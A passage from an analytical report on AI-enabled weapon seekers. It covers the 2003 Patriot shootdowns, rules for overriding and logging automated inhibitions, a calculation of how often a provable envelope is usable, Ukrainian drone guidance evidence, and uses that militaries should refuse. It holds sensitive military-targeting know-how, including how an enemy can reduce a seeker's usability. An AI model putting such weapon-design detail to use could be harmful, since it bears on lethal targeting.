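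A British Tornado was the first to be lost, late on March 22. It was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other programmed criteria, including the lack of a reply to IFF, a radio system that identifies friendly aircraft. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

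The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for the unencrypted version. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring unit and knew little about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

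The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate US Central Command inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board concluded that those rules weren't robust enough.

The Tornado's crew also had fallback procedures for a failed IFF, but they could use them only if they knew about the failure, and the cockpit probably gave no warning. Patriot treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of an enemy. Designers should be wary of both faults in a learned weapon, where a failed haze sensor or a lost link could easily go unreported or count as permission to fire.

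Eleven days later, on April 2, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary of the military's inquiry did not explain the mistake or the violation. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings and decided against disciplinary action.

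According to unofficial histories of the war, commanders had restricted automatic firing after the loss of the Tornado. Crews kept their launchers on standby so the system couldn't fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared on April 2, a crew made its launchers ready, and the software, still in automatic mode, fired. The official summary has too little detail to confirm this. If the histories are right, one routine step removed the restriction, and nobody had to decide separately to fire.

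The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, which involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. Two wrongful firings in a million observations would be an error rate of 1 in 500,000, far lower than the example seeker's standard of 1 in 100.

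The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. More involvement alone wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the label. A seeker's operator who sees only the network's label and a confidence score would be in much the same position.

### Who may override an inhibition

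The Department of Defense requires procedures for turning a weapon's functions on and off, and its AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the directive does not specify who may order an attack after the weapon's own software has blocked it. The duty to use weapons consistently with their testing still applies, so an override can't make it acceptable to use a weapon in untested conditions.

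Any operator should be able to stop the seeker. Permission to override an inhibition should depend on what caused it:

| Cause of the inhibition | Who may override it |
|---|---|
| Excessive range or look-down angle | Nobody, because the munition can change its position |
| Target outside the search area | Nobody on the crew. The authority that approved the area may approve a new one. |
| Failed self-test or wrong software version | Nobody |
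| Unfamiliar picture, with all measured conditions inside the envelope | An operator who can identify the target from another source |
| Untested condition, such as snow | Nobody under the current directive. A senior commander could do so before launch if the Pentagon changed it. |

An operator may have information that the monitor lacks only when the picture is unfamiliar. A second drone might show that the strange shape is a tank with a new metal cage. Looking again at the seeker's own picture provides weaker evidence, especially if the network's label is still on the screen.

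Operators can also make things worse. The University of York warns that someone who doesn't understand what a system is doing may override safe behaviour, and that people lose skill at tasks they rarely perform. It also warns of confusion when the system and the operator each act as if the other were in charge. The seeker's display should always show whether an attack is blocked and who has the authority to allow it. An override should apply to one target and expire after a minute or two, so it doesn't become a general permission.

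Commanders will sometimes want to override an inhibition because the target is valuable. A target's value may justify accepting more risk, but it isn't evidence that the seeker has identified the target correctly.

### Recording overrides

The Defense Science Board noted that investigators of the Patriot incidents often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed. The directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't specifically require a log of overrides. The Senate's draft defence act comes closer, since it would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection.

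A useful log entry for the seeker would contain the picture, the measured conditions, the monitor's score, the software version and the cause of the inhibition. It would also name anyone who overrode the inhibition and give the reason, the time available and, later, what the object turned out to be. If the radio link is too weak to send a full picture before impact, a small crop of the target is much better than nothing.

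The log should include the alarms that operators obeyed. Otherwise analysts can't tell how many proper attacks the monitor prevented, and an operator who overrides everything may look successful. With the monitor described earlier, about half of all alarms are false when 5% of candidates are outside the envelope. If an operator overrode every alarm, about half of the resulting attacks would be on candidates inside the envelope, and many of the rest might still hit real targets by luck.

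If operators override 40 of 50 alarms, the service needs to find out whether the monitor is too sensitive or the operators have stopped paying attention. Identifying the objects that triggered the alarms would usually show which. Someone outside the unit should do this work. Routine reviews should be separate from disciplinary ones, because an operator who expects punishment for every override has a reason to write a vague explanation.

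## Judging whether a provable envelope is wide enough to be useful

Each safeguard makes the example seeker attack less often. Orders keep it out of snow, its monitor blocks unfamiliar vehicles, and a lapsed approval grounds every munition at once. A commander could fairly ask whether a weapon with these limits is worth buying. With invented but plausible figures, the seeker is usable in about 43% of cases, and an enemy who learns its limits can reduce that considerably. This may still be enough, because the alternatives often fail too. In Ukraine, most missions with small piloted drones succeed only 10% to 15% of the time. But whether an envelope is wide enough depends on the task, and for some tasks nobody can currently show an adequate envelope, however narrow.

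### The objection

Testers can prove performance only in conditions that they can reproduce many times, such as clear air, open fields and known vehicles. An enemy who expects an attack prefers smoke, forests, towns and camouflage nets. Soldiers may therefore seldom meet the conditions in which performance is easiest to prove, and they will meet them less often as the enemy learns. For example, once enemy crews notice that vehicles in scrub survive, they will park there. A commander who stays within the proven limits can then use the weapon only against careless opponents.

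The seeker's test plan would take more than three years at 20 trials a day, and the enemy may have new vehicles by then. The envelope also covers the conditions in which a commander least needs a learned model, because a human pilot can recognise a tank in an open field on a clear day.

US policy gives the objection some support. Under the Department of Defense directive, a loss of function caused by jamming, decoys or "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" is a failure. The directive's definition of minimising failure also requires the weapon to meet mission objectives, which rules out "never engaging targets". A seeker that attacks nothing therefore doesn't meet the definition, even though it causes no unintended engagements.

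The definition doesn't specify how much risk a given amount of usefulness justifies. It also doesn't require any one weapon to work everywhere, since a commander can often meet the mission's objectives with a different weapon. It is a good reason to measure usefulness, but not to extend an envelope beyond what the evidence supports.

Contrary to the objection, the weapon can also be useful against tanks that stay outside its envelope. A tank company that moves only in fog or stays in the woods to avoid the weapon isn't attacking across the fields, and that may be most of what a defender wants. The weapon's effect is much less useful to an attacker who has to drive the same company out of a town.

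### How often the example seeker could be used

Suppose that, among enemy vehicles on farmland, visibility is adequate in 85% of cases, there is no snow in 80%, the munition can reach a permitted viewing angle in 90%, and the target is a listed type in 70%. If these conditions are independent, the seeker is usable in

$$0.85 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \approx 0.43$$

or 43% of cases. None of the four limits looks severe, yet together they rule out more than half of the attacks. If only half of the enemy's vehicles are on farmland in the first place, the seeker is usable against about 21% of them.

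The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since snow and poor visibility often occur together. Suppose visibility is adequate in 95% of cases without snow and 45% of cases with it, which still averages 85%. Because the bad conditions overlap, visibility is adequate and snow absent in 76% of cases, compared with 68% if the conditions were independent, and the seeker is usable in 48%.

An enemy can instead reduce how often the seeker is usable. Suppose crews hide their tanks in good weather and move them in bad weather, so that listed types make up only 60% of targets when visibility is adequate and there is no snow, and 91% at other times. Listed types still make up 70% of targets overall, but the seeker is usable in only 37% of cases.

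With these four figures fixed, availability can be anywhere from 25% to 70%. It is 25% if the bad conditions never overlap, because they then rule out 15%, 20%, 10% and 30% of cases, or 75% in total. It is 70% if the other three conditions occur only when the target is unlisted, because only that 30% of cases is then ruled out. An enemy can also change the figures, for instance by making smoke, so availability could fall below 25%.

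How long each bad condition lasts also matters. Haze may clear by the afternoon, but if all the snow falls in one ten-week winter, the seeker is unusable for those ten weeks and usable in 54% of cases during the rest of the year. A commander under attack can't wait for better weather, as one planning an attack sometimes can.

### Which limit to widen first

If a limit is met in a share $p$ of cases, independently of the other limits, removing it multiplies availability by $1/p$. The limit that rules out the most cases is therefore the most valuable to remove. The ranking of the other limits changes when snow and poor visibility coincide, as in the example above.

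| Limit removed | Usable, if conditions are independent | Usable, if snow and poor visibility often coincide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% |
| Listed target types | 61% | 68% |
| No snow | 54% | 54% |
| Adequate visibility | 50% | 50% |
| Permitted viewing angle | 48% | 53% |

Making the seeker work in snow adds 11 percentage points of availability in the first case but only about 6 in the second, because visibility is also too low on many snowy days. Solving snow and visibility together would raise availability from 48% to 63%, more than the sum of the two separate gains, so developers who judge each improvement alone could reject both.

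Nobody can remove the limit on target types completely, since the unlisted 30% may include dozens of vehicle types. Suppose half of that 30% is a single type of armoured carrier. Adding it to the list would raise availability to 52% if the conditions are independent, slightly less than removing the snow limit would. If snow and poor visibility coincide, adding the carrier gives 58% and removing the snow limit gives 54%, so the carrier should come first.

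The carrier is a reasonable addition because few civilian vehicles resemble it. Military supply lorries might make up as much of the unlisted 30%, but a seeker trained to attack them would have to distinguish them from civilian lorries in a thermal image. Adding them would raise availability by the same amount, but it might also increase the number of civilians killed. Availability should therefore never be the only measure developers try to improve.

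Easing the viewing-angle limit offers the smallest or nearly the smallest gain, but it may be the easiest limit to address. Better route planning could bring the munition to a permitted angle more often without changing the recognition model or its envelope.

### Terminal guidance and target recognition in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on what narrow AI functions add in combat. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and a mission with one small drone can occupy three to six people.

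The clearest success is terminal guidance, in which a pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and software steers the drone through the final approach even if jamming cuts the radio link. Trench Art reports that the technique spread widely to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem for Ukraine's drone campaign.

The most useful figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. Front-line operators said that most missions with small, cheap drones have a 10% to 15% chance of success, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30% to 50%. The study puts the rate with autonomous navigation at around 70% to 80%, which reduces the number of drones a unit needs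 per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

They didn't come from a controlled trial, though, and the units with the new software may also have had better pilots or easier targets. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* gives a similar figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes guidance modules. He said preliminary results from one brigade showed an increase from 20% to 80%. CSIS had also interviewed Azhnyuk, so the two figures may not be independent. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper she suspected that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

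Users are less enthusiastic about moving targets. According to manufacturers' figures in the CSIS study, one system can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 km an hour and another at up to 80. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit has tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Both accounts could be right if the manufacturers measured speed on a smooth road. A published envelope would resolve such disagreements.

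The success rates also measure an easier task than the example seeker's. In these missions a person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to keep following it. Operators accept a strike within a "reasonable radius", which means hitting the tank somewhere. A rate of 75% therefore shows that the drone usually reaches the target, but not how often the software would have picked the right vehicle by itself.

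Target recognition has improved more slowly. CSIS found that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Fog, rain, snow, darkness, towns, decoys and camouflage still impair it. In the study's summary, CSIS credits AI with countering decoys, but in the chapter on recognition it lists them among the most pressing problems. The chapter is more convincing, because engineers still have to keep retraining their models against new decoys.

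Some developers acknowledge in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* that the software behaves differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. This admission deserves more weight than their success rates because they have no commercial reason to make it. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a drone had to find a parked car from photographs another drone had taken. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car.

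Ukrainian companies often train small models on small datasets, so the models can run on cheap chips and be updated quickly. CSIS says the models are retrained frequently as decoys and camouflage change, but doesn't say whether that means every few days or every few months. The data also limit what the models can distinguish. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but nobody has solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

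Much of this evidence dates from 2025, and the technology is changing fast. In mid-2026, CSIS found that no country had yet fielded a drone that performs a whole mission by itself, although the same analysis describes Russia as fielding "fully autonomous systems". In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

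These success rates help to answer the objection. Weapons should be compared by how often they are usable multiplied by how often they then succeed. Suppose a piloted drone can fly in 80% of cases and succeeds in 15% of those, while a seeker is usable in 43% and succeeds in 75% of those. The drone then succeeds in 12% of all cases and the seeker in about 32%.

| Weapon | Usable | Succeeds when used | Targets hit, as a share of all cases |
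|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Highly skilled pilot | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Seeker | 43% | 75% | 32% |
| Seeker inside its envelope, ordinary pilot outside it | 80% | 47% | 38% |

The narrow weapon hits nearly three times as many targets as an ordinary pilot and about as many as a very good one. Using both is better still. The 75% is a high estimate for the seeker, because it comes from drones whose targets a person chose. But even at 40%, the seeker would hit 17% of all targets, more than the ordinary pilot.

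### Choosing narrower tasks

One reply to the objection is to pick tasks whose conditions vary little instead of looking for a weapon that works everywhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) supports this with the engineering argument that machine learning is easier to put on drones when the task is specific and predictable, such as terminal guidance. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

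The gain comes largely from having fewer harmless objects to confuse with targets. The seeker passed 30 harmless vehicles in its search over farmland and had a 26% chance of mislabeling at least one. At the same error rate, it would have a 2% chance if it passed two fishing boats on the open sea.

Interceptors that attack Russia's Shahed-type drones are a promising example. The targets fly fast, manoeuvre to avoid interception and cross a large country, so software that reacts without a radio delay has an advantage. Attacking another drone by mistake wastes money rather than killing people, as a mistaken attack on a bus would. The Kyiv Independent calls interceptors one of AI's most promising uses in the war, although Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptor models still lacked AI.

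Controlled airspace and the open sea are less simple than they look. Patriot's mistakes in 2003 happened in controlled airspace, and American software for recognising Chinese ships had trouble with sea spray on the lens. Ships also come into port, where warships, ferries and fishing boats are close together, so an approval for "ships at sea" should state a minimum distance from the coast and from shipping lanes. A provable envelope can be wide enough to be useful for these air and sea tasks, but that doesn't help an army that has to fight among farms and villages.

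### Using several specialised models

Developers could also train separate models for summer fields, snow and desert. Ukraine's small models suggest that this is practical, and a specialised model may need less data and computing power than a general one.

However, each model needs its own envelope. Covering snowy fields at the seeker's present ranges and haze levels would add 36 test cells. Someone also has to choose the right model. A crew can load the winter version before launch if they see snow on the ground. But haze can thicken during the flight, so choosing between models for clear and hazy air might need additional software, which testers would also have to examine.

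Running every specialised model at once doesn't remove the need to choose the right one for the conditions. If the munition attacks whenever any of three models reports a target, and each model mislabels 1% of harmless vehicles as targets, the combined rate could approach 3%. Requiring all three to agree would reduce false labels but make the weapon miss more targets, especially those that only one model had learned to recognise. Specialised models are therefore most useful where the condition that determines which one to use changes slowly and is easy for a person to see.

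### Asking a person to confirm the target

Outside the core envelope, the seeker could find a possible target and wait for a person to confirm it. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a US Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026 in which a counter-drone turret needed human authorisation to fire, even though the exercise included autonomous trucks and drone swarms.

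Operator confirmation widens the usable range by less than it first appears to. The seeker is outside its envelope in 57% of cases. If the radio link works in half of those, and the operator can identify the target from the picture in 60% of the cases with a link, confirmation adds 17 percentage points to the 43% of cases inside the envelope, for a total of 60%. Jamming and haze account for most of the shortfall, and an enemy can increase at least the jamming. Confirmation also takes up operators' time, which autonomy is supposed to free.

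A person's approval doesn't prove that the rest of the weapon works. The software must still follow the right vehicle, perhaps past similar ones, through shadows and behind trees. Testers should treat "a person chooses, the software tracks" as a separate mode with its own envelope. That envelope will probably be much wider than the one for recognition, because the software can track a chosen object without identifying it. The Ukrainian results suggest this, and this reply has more combat evidence behind it than the others.

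### Retesting quickly

If the enemy changes the conditions, developers can retrain the model and test it again. The Department of Defense directive requires tests of AI-enabled weapons to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. It also requires senior officials to verify, before fielding, that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Maven's recovery in Ukraine shows that retraining can work.

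Retraining a model is usually faster than proving its envelope. Developers might update a small model in days, but testing 36 new cells for snow would take about 18 months at 20 trials a day. If a service fields each update as soon as developers finish it, it will be relying on an envelope that was proven for an earlier version of the model.

Testers can shorten the wait by proving fewer cells at a time. A unit that attacks only from under 2 km, in clear air, over bare snowy fields and within one band of look-down angles needs just three cells, because concealment is the only condition it can't control. Those cells take 45 days. The unit could start with them while testers work on the others, so the envelope would grow during the winter. This approach works well for a season or a new vehicle, which last for months, but poorly for decoys that the enemy can redesign in a week.

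### Comparing the seeker with what would replace it

A seeker with a known error rate may still be better than the alternative, and people also make mistakes. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

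One incident can't provide an error rate, and armed forces rarely measure how often soldiers misidentify targets in combat. The available figures favour people on some tasks and software on others. Soldiers scored 84% at recognising tanks, compared with about 60% for Maven, but many drone pilots miss far more often than guided drones do. A fair comparison gives people and software the same scenes, the same time and the same penalty for a wrong attack.

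The comparison should also cover the whole weapon. Suppose that destroying a tank near a village with unguided artillery kills 0.2 villagers on average. Suppose the seeker passes five harmless vehicles per launch, an attack on one of them kills two people, and 80% of launches destroy the tank. If $e$ is the share of harmless vehicles that it mislabels as targets and attacks, the expected deaths per tank destroyed are roughly

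$$\frac{5 \times e \times 2}{0.8} = 12.5\,e$$

At an error rate $e$ of 1%, the seeker kills about 0.13 people per tank, fewer than the artillery, and it continues to kill fewer as long as $e$ is below 1.6%. Testers could show that $e$ is below 1.6% with 186 error-free trials in a cell, compared with 299 for the 1% standard. Comparing the seeker with artillery therefore reduces the testing needed here, but somebody still has to measure $e$.

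It can also raise the standard. If the seeker destroys the tank on only 40% of launches in snow, commanders need twice as many launches, and the seeker beats the artillery only if $e$ is below 0.8%. Proving that $e$ is that low would take 373 trials per cell.

Comparing averages misses two differences. An exhausted platoon leader's mistake is confined to one ridge, but every seeker with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, and an enemy who discovers it can trigger it repeatedly. Also, the alternative to using a seeker is sometimes a piloted drone an hour later, or no attack at all, rather than artillery.

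### Uses that armed forces should refuse

For some uses, none of these replies is enough. The clearest case is software that chooses individual people to attack in places where civilians live. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier tries to infer intent from behaviour and context, and often gets it wrong. To measure a model on such scenes, a tester would need many examples with known answers, and the difference between a child playing and a child planting a bomb may not be visible in the image.

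Ramos argues that AI is structurally incapable of judgment in close combat, regardless of data or computing power. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others treat such gaps as temporary. Armed forces can refuse this use today without settling that dispute, because nobody can state conditions under which a model reliably separates fighters from civilians, and fighters can imitate civilians whenever they choose. Haze limits, extra cells and a better monitor don't address either problem.

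Long-range drones that choose their own targets are a similar case. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine has no intention of allowing this any time soon, because the drones spend too much of their flight over Russian cities and civilians. Ukraine still uses long-range drones, but people select the targets. Its reluctance is significant because its army is smaller than its opponent's, which gives it a strong reason to want more autonomy.

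A service should refuse a use if some condition can cause grave errors, nobody can check or limit that condition before an attack, and the model fails or can't be tested when that condition is at its worst. For the example seeker, attacks on supply lorries in a town would meet all three criteria. Attacks on tanks in snow would not, because a crew can see snow and testers can run trials in it. The seeker is only unproven in snow, so a service that needs it in winter should pay for the tests.

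Refusing to use a weapon puts a military at a disadvantage if its enemy doesn't also refuse. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia learns from every engagement. But it proposes experimenting in training and exercises that the United States controls, which a service can do without attacking anyone. Russia's willingness to field a weapon also isn't evidence that the weapon distinguishes its targets. The directive's rule against "never engaging targets" doesn't prevent refusal either, because the directive still requires the risk of unintended engagements to be acceptable, and nobody can show that it is for these uses.
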